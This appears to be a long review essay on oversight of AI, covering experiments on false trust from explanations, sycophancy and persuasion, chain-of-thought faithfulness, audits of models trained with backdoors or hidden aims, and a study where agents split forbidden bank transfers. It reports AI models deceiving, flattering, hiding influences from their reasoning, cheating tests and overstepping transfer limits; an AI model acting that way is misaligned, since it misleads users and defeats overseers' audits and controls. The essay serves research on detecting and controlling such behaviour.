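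Most of these tasks are unlike the cases that worry alignment researchers, because anyone can judge a beer review without help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves, so they recruited people who had finished secondary school. They gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a notoriously hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model released in 2025 that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

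Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups. The share of wrong answers that each group accepted can be worked out from the paper's results:

| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
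| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Seeing an argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only the group that saw arguments on both sides accepted clearly more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, but they still accepted almost half of the wrong answers. Their judgements were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

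These differences are small for groups of 25. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so chance could easily produce a gap of six points. Palod and colleagues also overstate one result. They write that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments raised "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But the group that saw only the answer had the highest share, at 47 per cent. The experiment gives some reason to prefer two-sided explanations, but a larger study is needed to test the claim that explanations were worse than no explanation.

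The design may matter more than the result. Researchers can score an experiment only if they know the right answers, so they usually choose short tasks that have already been solved. Here they knew the answers but the participants could not work them out. Similarly, when a doctor uses software with more medical knowledge than she has, an expert might supply the answer that would otherwise be known only in hindsight. The method still fails for advice that no expert can check, such as a design for a fusion generator or a treatment for a disease nobody yet understands. The results from beer reviews and exam questions are weak evidence of how people would handle such advice, though it would be surprising if they found it easier.

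### Explanations and controls that make checking easier

Human-centred designers can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong kind of explanation. When an AI gives an argument for its answer, the user has to judge whether the argument is good, which may be as hard as solving the problem. These designers would rather give the user something that makes the answer easier to check. For example, a driver may be unable to calculate the fastest route herself, but if the planned route is drawn on a map, she can quickly see that it crosses a bridge she knows is closed and reject it.

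Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered general-knowledge questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources and inconsistencies in the model's text made them rely less on wrong answers. Inconsistencies are easy to check for because a reader who sees a model give two different dates for the same battle knows, without looking anything up, that at least one is wrong.

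However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in such studies inspect the evidence behind the links. Sources can therefore reduce overreliance on average while leaving most claims unchecked. In the hospital, a link to the dosing guideline for frail patients would protect them only if the doctor opened it or the software displayed the relevant line beside the dose.

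An AI can also give users something to check by showing the case against its answer. In a pilot study with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues highlighted words that suggested a positive review in one colour and words that suggested a negative review in another. People were less inclined to follow wrong advice than when they saw highlights for the AI's answer alone, presumably because they could no longer stop reading after a positive first sentence. In the main study, the researchers therefore showed both sides when the AI was unsure and one side when it was confident.

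This made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but it did not significantly improve their final accuracy. Doubting a wrong answer helps only if the person can then find the right one. Also, the AI had high confidence in one of its eight mistakes on each set of reviews, so participants saw only the argument for the wrong answer in that case.

Confidence scores have a similar weakness. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which people relied less on a language model when it expressed uncertainty. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant improvement when they told people how unsure their scripted AI was. Relying less on AI is also not enough. According to Palod and colleagues, Bo and colleagues tried several ways to reduce people's overreliance on a language model. Overreliance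 fell, but people did not become better at telling good advice from bad.

Sliders and previews, which are central to Shneiderman's designs, may have an advantage over all these explanations. A doctor who moves the slider for kidney function can test the software without knowing the correct dose. She only needs to know that the dose should fall as kidney function worsens, which is much easier to know. Because she is testing the software directly instead of reading its explanation, it matters less whether that explanation is faithful.

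Bansal, Buçinca and Palod did not test controls of this kind, and Shneiderman's HomeFinder sliders helped people search for information, not catch a tool's errors. Researchers could run a more demanding test by giving doctors software with a known fault, such as ignoring frailty, and comparing how many found the fault using sliders with how many found it using a written explanation. They would also have to count how many doctors used the sliders when they had 40 prescriptions to sign.

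### Advice that changes the user's mind

The user's judgement is supposed to check the tool, but the tool's output can change that judgement. The discussion so far has treated the judgement as fixed and covered only how good a check it is. Yudkowsky's story of the deadly prophecy is an extreme example of such a change, and researchers have now studied milder versions with real systems.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them too much. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on questions about personal problems. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people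 ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took their side in 51 per cent of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse the user's behaviour, about as often as commercial models do, or to disapprove of it. Afterwards, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants read a single reply about an imaginary dispute.

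The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people tended to take neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the criticism the other group received. Either way, a short conversation changed how people saw events they had lived through.

Two of the usual safeguards, labelling AI replies and relying on users to recognise flattery as a fault, did not help. In one experiment the researchers told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. People also rated the agreeable replies as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again, and many described it as objective or fair.

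Cheng and colleagues point out that developers who train models on users' ratings would therefore tend to reward flattery. Their experiments did not test this, but the mechanism is the same as in the prescribing software trained to win doctors' acceptance. Usability studies might miss the problem, because people who have just had a pleasant and apparently fair-minded conversation would have no complaint to report.

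*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI could change people's minds and compared it with expert human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The models were fairly recent, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

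The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers who had worked on the charity's behalf raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

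The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, which would take more than an hour to check at two minutes each. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. This suggests that interface design can reduce the advantage, since a designer can limit how much text a system sends at once, though such a limit does not make the remaining claims true.

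Participants also could not tell which claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on whoever builds and deploys the system.

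Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about the long-term influence of a single conversation on someone's politics, but the fading matters less when a doctor signs a prescription within minutes of reading the advice.

All these systems only displayed text, so by Karnofsky's definition they were tools. The researchers chose the persuasive AI's goal and strategy, but the people whose minds it changed had no such control. A drug company that supplied prescribing software could likewise have full control over a tool that steers doctors towards its products. When Shneiderman asks for human control, he means control by the user, and a hospital would also need to know who else controls the software.

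The evidence does not show how people would fare against a model with a hidden aim. Buçinca's AI made scripted mistakes, Bansal's misread some reviews, and DeepSeek R1 got some sums wrong. None of those errors had been selected for their power to convince the person reading them. Cheng's and Hackenburg's chatbots were more purposeful, but the researchers had given them their instructions and knew what to look for. The share of errors people caught in these experiments is therefore probably higher than the share a doctor would notice if training had made the errors convincing.

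## Experiments on what models compute and what they say about it

A hospital that doubts its prescribing software can watch how doctors use it, but it can also ask the software why it recommended a dose. Asking is easy, but the answer shows what drove the recommendation only if the explanation is faithful. Specialists can also examine the calculation itself, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. Its aim is mechanistic transparency, meaning knowledge of the computation inside a model. Researchers have tested both approaches by planting influences or aims in models and checking whether either approach revealed them. Neither is yet reliable enough to show that a model can be trusted.

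### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts them, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all its activations, but finding out what they mean is hard.

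Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain a standard experiment with a pair of landmarks:

1. The researcher gives the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris", and saves the activations.
2. She gives it "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
3. She runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

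If the model now produces "Paris", the transplanted numbers were enough to change the city. If it still produces "Rome", the relevant information is somewhere else. The swap is a causal intervention because the researcher changes one part of the calculation, leaves the rest alone and checks the output. In practice, researchers repeat the swap across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

Reading an activation without changing it gives weaker evidence. For example, a researcher might train a probe, a small program that predicts some property from activations, and find that it identifies frail patients. The prescribing model would then contain information about frailty, but it might not use that information to set doses. To find out, the researcher would have to alter the part of the activation that carries the information and see whether the dose changed.

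Researchers would like to describe a model's calculation in terms of concepts, and for this they look for features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, define a feature as a structure in a model's activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and affects what the model does with it. A feature is seldom a single neuron (one number in the list), because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes features as complex patterns of many neurons firing together. A common assumption is that an activation *h* is roughly a weighted sum of such patterns:

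h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the fixed pattern for one concept, and each α is how strongly that concept is present in the current input. Researchers often find the patterns by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from a few patterns in a large set. It can extract millions of patterns without researchers specifying the concepts in advance. The weighted-sum assumption holds for some concepts but not others.

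Once researchers have a pattern, they can add it to the activations or subtract it. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot that tells a patient to go to hospital after fainting, then gives way when he insists that it is only stress. Researchers could collect pairs of texts, one in which the chatbot stands firm and one in which it gives way, and record the activations for each. Subtracting the average activations for giving way from those for standing firm produces a "steering vector". Adding this vector while the chatbot writes should make it less likely to back down, though such vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples.

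Intervening on a model is quite different from asking it to explain itself. When a doctor asks the prescribing software for its reasons, the same training that produced the recommendation also produces the reply. In an intervention, the researcher makes a change and observes the effect, so she doesn't have to believe anything the model writes.

### Whether models report what influenced them

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A doctor or a hospital's safety team could read it, but they need to know whether it mentions what influenced the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a biasing cue to the prompt. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, using cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

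In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a larger test on models trained to reason at length. Its researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without hints. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. Two other papers give lower figures for the same study, perhaps because the rate varied considerably with the model and the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts it at less than 20 per cent and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) at 1 to 20 per cent.

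One of Anthropic's results is especially relevant to the prescribing software that developers rewarded when doctors accepted its advice. When reward training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so in their written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose developers have released them for anyone to run, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. He counted a hint as influential if a model gave a different answer without it and switched to the suggested one with it, which happened 10,276 times. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint. It had in 70 per cent of cases overall, from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The kind of hint made a big difference:

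| What the hint claimed | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% |

The models were most open about hints that sounded like cheating and least open about social pressure. This is a concern in hospitals, because a doctor who types "I assume the usual dose is fine?" is applying social pressure without meaning to.

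Young's rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but this is weak evidence that models have become more faithful. For DeepSeek R1, which both studies tested, Young found a rate of 75 per cent and Anthropic 39. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient and DeepSeek may have updated the model. The choice of judge matters a lot. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other AI judges, put the overall rate at 83 per cent and raised one model's rate from 68 to 99. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

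However, users may never see the reasoning. Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answer separately. On average, about 88 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and a short reply has little room for anything else. Still, a doctor who sees only the final recommendation could miss an influence that a reviewer with the full reasoning would find.

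A model that mentions a hint may not have described everything that influenced its answer. The test covers only the influences that researchers planted, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* notes recent findings that a model might settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning itself and checks whether the rest of the text follows them. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning contributed little to it.

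Imperfect reasoning can still be useful to someone who reads a lot of it. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a model's reasoning can help people monitor the model even if it doesn't match the calculation exactly. Suppose a note from a drug company influences ten of the software's recommendations, and the reasoning mentions the note 70 per cent of the time, independently. A reviewer who reads all ten explanations is almost certain to find at least one mention. At 2 per cent, the rate Anthropic found after training by reward, the chance is about 18 per cent. At either rate, a doctor who reads one explanation and finds no mention of the note cannot conclude that it did not influence the recommendation.

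### Auditing models that hide an aim

Researchers plant hints in prompts to test whether a model reports their influence. They have also planted aims through training, then tried to remove or detect them. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Testing such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would not have revealed the problem. The usual safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training against known bad examples often taught the model to conceal it better.

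A follow-up study trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether the bad behaviour was about to appear. Given one prompt that triggered the behaviour and one that did not, a probe would rank the triggering prompt higher more than 99 per cent of the time. Of the results here, this one best supports the view that examining a model's internals can reveal what behavioural tests miss. But a deliberately planted trigger may leave a clearer trace than an aim that develops by accident, and Barez and colleagues point out that detecting the behaviour did not remove it.

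In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a real audit. One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this. Prescribing software that has learned what makes doctors click "accept" would have a similar aim. Other teams, who had not been told the language model's aim, then had to find it using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

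*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden aim. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. One failure is too few to establish how much the data mattered. Still, the audit shows that skilled people can find a hidden aim in a model trained to conceal it. It also suggests that a hospital's auditors should ask the supplier for training records as well as a copy of the model. It gives less support to the idea that looking inside a model is enough.

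Sheshadri and colleagues then ran a much larger contest with an AI auditor in place of human teams. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

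With ordinary chat alone, the auditor found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The most helpful additions did not involve the model's internals:

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper that chooses the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
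| A steering vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the auditor had this model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked for Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the method used to instil it. None of the tools that examined activations helped the auditor identify this behaviour.

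Those tools helped on some of the easier models, where they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent. On models trained more robustly against confession, the auditor did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Sometimes the tool found good evidence that the auditor failed to use. One model cheated at programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was very close to the hidden behaviour, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, which led the auditor to pursue false leads.

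The odds that an audit would protect a hospital could be higher or lower than these figures. The auditor had ten guesses and knew that every model was hiding something, so the experiment does not show how often it would accuse a sound model. Narrow training of this kind may also leave traces that are easier to find than those of a fault acquired during ordinary training. On the other hand, a more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might make better use of the evidence. Even the successful outside tests needed access that a doctor using a finished application doesn't have, since she can't choose the opening words of its reply or have it write her side of the conversation.

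### The same models with and without the ability to act

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared a model that only writes with the same model when it can act, which none of these audits did. The paper uses "tool" differently from the older debate, to mean a function that a model can call, such as one that transfers money. Giving a model tools therefore turns it from a tool in Karnofsky's sense into an agent.

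The researchers tested two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. They wrote 50 requests of each of five kinds. Each model received every request three times: once when it could only reply in text, once when it could make transfers and the bank let forbidden ones through, and once when it could make transfers but the bank blocked forbidden ones. There were 1,500 trials in total.

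In text, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral did so in 2 per cent of the requests that claimed special authority, and in 18 per cent of those that needed arithmetic or described an emergency. The abstract's claim of perfect compliance in text is therefore wrong for Mistral. When the models could make transfers, they made or attempted forbidden ones at these rates:

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
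|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims authority to override the rules | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

In one example, someone asked for a transfer of $2,000 as an internal correction. Without access to the transfer function, the model replied that the amount exceeded the limit. With access, it said it would make two transactions and sent $1,000 twice, although nobody had suggested splitting the payment.

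The human-centred camp can fairly cite this as evidence that a tool is safer than an agent of equal capability, at least for these two models and this task. The model, the request and the rules stayed the same, but giving the model the ability to act changed its response from a refusal to a forbidden payment. In these trials, a bank that used Llama as an adviser would have received only acceptable advice.

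Alignment researchers can draw a different lesson from the same refusals. Llama would have scored perfectly on a text-only test, but that score would have been no guide to how it behaved with real transfers. Its good answers in text evidently didn't come from a general disposition to keep to the limit. A hospital could be misled in the same way if it tested its prescribing software only as an adviser and then connected it to the pump because of the results.

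Part of the difference follows from the design of the comparison, since a model without a transfer function cannot make a forbidden transfer. But requests that drew no bad advice in text led to many bad actions, which is the informative result. Some of these actions may look worse than they are. A model that submits an over-limit transfer could be carelessly leaving the check to the bank's software, though splitting the payment is harder to excuse.

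Yu and colleagues overinterpret their results. On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers 82 per cent of the time when the bank blocked them, but completed them only 41 per cent of the time when the bank did not. They conclude that outside controls suppressed about half of the violations. But the lower figure comes from the trials in which the bank blocked nothing, so the bank's controls cannot explain the gap. They also propose that the ability to act opens a separate pathway in the model, which safety training on language does not govern. That may be right, but they did not examine the model's activations. The study covers one task and two fairly old models, and the researchers designed the requests as stress tests, so the rates are weak evidence of how often newer agents break rules in ordinary work.

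It also does not test supertools, because no person received the text. Mistral's bad advice moved no money in the experiment, but a bank clerk might have followed it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend letting a model propose actions while something outside it authorises them, with human confirmation for medium-risk actions and independent checks for dangerous ones. This would keep much of the advantage of the text-only condition. With the pump, a request from the model could never change a dose by itself.

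### What each kind of transparency can support

A user-facing explanation can help a doctor judge a recommendation. If the explanation for a usual dose is that the patient's kidneys are healthy, she can look up the kidney results and reject the dose if they are bad. Because she is checking a fact about the patient, this works even if the explanation is unfaithful to how the software chose the dose. But she learns almost nothing from it about the next prescription. Experiments on users have also found that a persuasive explanation can make people accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

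Understanding how a model works could support trust in many outputs at once. If researchers established that the software always calculates doses from weight, age and kidney function, and uses nothing related to frailty, the hospital would know that the software was unsafe for every frail patient, including new patients. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. To rule out a hidden aim, somebody would have to understand the model's calculation well enough to know that it could not contain one.

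Nobody can yet do this for a large model. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who examine 30 per cent of a model's computation and report finding no mechanism for deception. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance beforehand that the model had such a mechanism, that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and that the researchers would certainly have recognised it in the part they examined. Finding nothing would lower the chance to about 7 per cent. If they had examined 90 per cent, it would fall to about 1 per cent. In practice, researchers often cannot say what share they have examined.

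Researchers can also misunderstand what they find. A feature with a sensible label may play no part in the model's later calculation. A group of components may be enough to produce a behaviour on the test examples, while other components produce it on other inputs. Researchers have made such mistakes even with small networks. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how a network had learned a type of abstract algebra. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. A hospital could likewise have good reasons to trust an explanation of its AI system that turns out to be wrong.

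Researchers may find the right mechanism and still be unable to fix it, because other parts of the model may take over when one is removed. Barez and colleagues write that many interpretability studies rely on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model leads directly to making it safer. Some researchers have responded by setting aside complete understanding and looking for methods that are useful now, such as monitoring activations for signs of deception. Others think only a complete causal account is enough, even if it takes enormous resources.

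Human-centred researchers object that such findings are no use to the people who rely on AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainability research, argues that explanations are valuable only if the people who receive them can understand and act on them. It exempts research on model internals done mainly for scientific understanding, but researchers who use such work to claim that a system is safe are asking people to rely on it. Mechanistic interpretability "largely remains developer-oriented", as *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) observes, and a doctor with 40 prescriptions to sign will not have time to inspect a model's activations.

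Lincroft and colleagues tried to make the methods usable by people without technical training. Their program lets someone drag an activation from one prompt to another and watch the answer change. A study with 61 non-experts did not establish whether it taught people more or less than an existing program that explains the parts of a language model. Lincroft's program did encourage people to experiment, since 21 of its 32 users wrote their own prompts, compared with one of 29 for the other program. In an earlier workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students tried a related method. Most of those who finished found something interesting, but one could not see how to draw firm conclusions about the model's general behaviour. A doctor who made one intriguing discovery about the prescribing software would have the same difficulty.

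The objection is right about doctors, but the case for studying internals still stands. Passengers rely on a jet engine's safety lock without inspecting the gauge in the landing gear, because engineers have inspected it for them. Patients could likewise benefit from specialists who examine the software and tell the hospital which uses to forbid. The specialists would need a copy of the model, which many suppliers don't provide, and the hospital would need some reason to trust the specialists. Shneiderman's outside oversight could supply both the copy and the reason for trust. Some human-centred researchers already want this kind of knowledge. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that examining outputs alone can't explain why models flatter or deceive, and recommends using interpretability for human-centred purposes.

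A finding about the software's internals might reach the doctor as a simple warning. Researchers could train a probe to recognise when the software was favouring an answer because doctors tend to accept it, and the screen could show a red mark beside that recommendation. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were bad, and the probe flagged 16 of them along with 5 per cent of the good ones, the doctor would see 65 red marks, 49 of them false. She might soon learn to ignore them. The developers would also have to avoid training the software to prevent red marks, because the software could then learn to give the same advice in a way the probe did not detect.

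## Whether deployed tools stay tools

Researchers turned Llama from an adviser into an agent by letting it make bank transfers, and any company that sells an AI adviser can do something similar. If most eventually do, few tools will be left, and evidence that tools are safer than agents will have little practical use.

### Gwern's argument

Gwern Branwen made this prediction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that buyers and developers have reasons to give tools more freedom to act. Much of the essay predates ChatGPT, so later events are a fair test of it.

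Gwern's argument is partly economic. People usually want results more than advice. For example, a driver who asks Google Maps for a route would rather get there without having to drive. A person who approves each step also limits how fast the work can go, as Amdahl's law implies. Gwern imagines a trading firm where a human supervisor takes up half the time spent on each trade.

The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the program and chose among its suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from mistakes by the opposing human, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Chess players could see this because every game has a clear result. A hospital would find it harder to tell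 when its doctors had stopped improving on the software's advice.

Gwern also argues that an AI able to choose actions will become more intelligent. Many of these actions take place inside the computer, such as choosing which examples to study or how long to work on a problem. For example, a program might have 1,000 blood samples arranged by concentration and need to find the level above which a test turns positive. If it picks each sample itself, it can start in the middle and discard half the remaining range each time, finding the cut-off in about ten tests. If it receives the samples in random order, it needs about 667 tests on average.

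Gwern's examples include AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It reached professional level by learning to predict moves from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that those records did not contain. Prescribing software trained only on doctors' records would also have gaps, because doctors avoid the most dangerous doses and the records would contain little information about them. Gwern concludes that a tool might be safe in the sense that it isn't an agent, yet very unsafe outside routine use.

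He adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. This is a large assumption in a hospital, where the agent might have to learn from harmed patients.

The argument about intelligence bears less on finished products than the economic one does. A Go program trained by self-play can display its move and leave a person to place the stone. Developers could also let a medical model practise on simulated patients and then sell it only as an adviser. It would still be a tool, but its training would have favoured whatever earned the reward, as happened with the software that learned to win doctors' acceptance. Gwern's point about learning is therefore mainly a reason to worry about what happens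 inside tools.

### Agents in use, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent for programmers, in February 2025, and OpenAI soon followed with Codex (Axios, *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, 2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of what happened next. It compares the use of Codex with that of ChatGPT up to June 2026. All the researchers worked for OpenAI, two as paid contractors, so they had data that outsiders lack, but OpenAI also profits when agents look successful.

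| Users | Share of active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of the text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Outside organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Few individual customers had used agents, but in organisations agents were producing more text than the chatbot. An agent that works for an hour produces far more text than a chatbot that answers one question, so the right-hand column overstates how often people chose an agent. OpenAI's staff are also a poor guide to other workplaces, because they can use as much AI as they like and have colleagues to teach them.

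The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number at over 5 million, about a fifth of them doing office work other than programming. The share of individual Codex users who requested a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the same period.

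ChatGPT, which Shneiderman counts as a supertool, has also changed. In one week in June, it used an external tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, in 21.9 per cent of its turns, compared with 60.3 per cent for Codex. In those turns it did more than display text, although a web search is a much more limited action than paying an invoice.

These figures do not measure how often a person approved each step, which separates a tool from an autonomous agent. The consulting firm Cognizant describes a relevant study in *エージェント時代の体験設計*, a Japanese blog post on designing for agents. In the study, which Anthropic published in February 2026, experienced users moved from approving individual actions towards watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Anthropic concluded that requiring approval for every action creates friction without adding value. Both companies have a commercial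 interest in agents, but approvals do take time, since ten of 30 seconds each add up to five minutes. Users may be right to supervise an agent less closely when it has a good record, but they would probably do the same with an agent whose mistakes looked convincing.

Some people now supervise several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 per cent of Codex users ran at least three together at some point each week, and Axios reported that a growing number of heavy users felt mentally "fried" by it. By October 2026 companies were also offering agents that keep working after the user has left. According to Huxiu's *当AI开始替你行动，界面开始不再像界面* (2026), a Chinese article about interfaces for such products, OpenAI presents its Dots agent as having its own cloud computer and ongoing responsibilities. The article describes a hypothetical traveller who tells an agent to book a business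 trip according to her past preferences and to ask her only if the cost exceeds 3,000 yuan or something looks risky, so she never sees most of the steps.

All this fits Gwern's prediction, but it does not show that his reasons were right. In *UX Roundup*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the growth among office workers. Codex originally required typed commands, which most office workers find hard to use, and the number using it rose sharply soon after OpenAI released ordinary desktop apps. He also mentions better models and new plugins, so the interface was probably only part of the cause. If he is right, the kind of design that human-centred researchers recommend made it easier for people to hand over control.

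### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Shneiderman argued against delegation long before language models existed. At two conferences in 1997 he debated Pattie Maes on whether people should operate software directly or hand tasks to software agents. Excerpts appear in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Shneiderman expected responsibility to be the central issue. He wanted users to understand the display, feel in control and be willing to answer for what they did. As an example, he showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotting age against the wait for a treatment decision. Some odd lines of dots looked like a software bug. Clicking on them revealed groups of teenagers from one county brought in on the same day on the same drugs charge. He doubted anyone could have programmed an agent to look for every such pattern.

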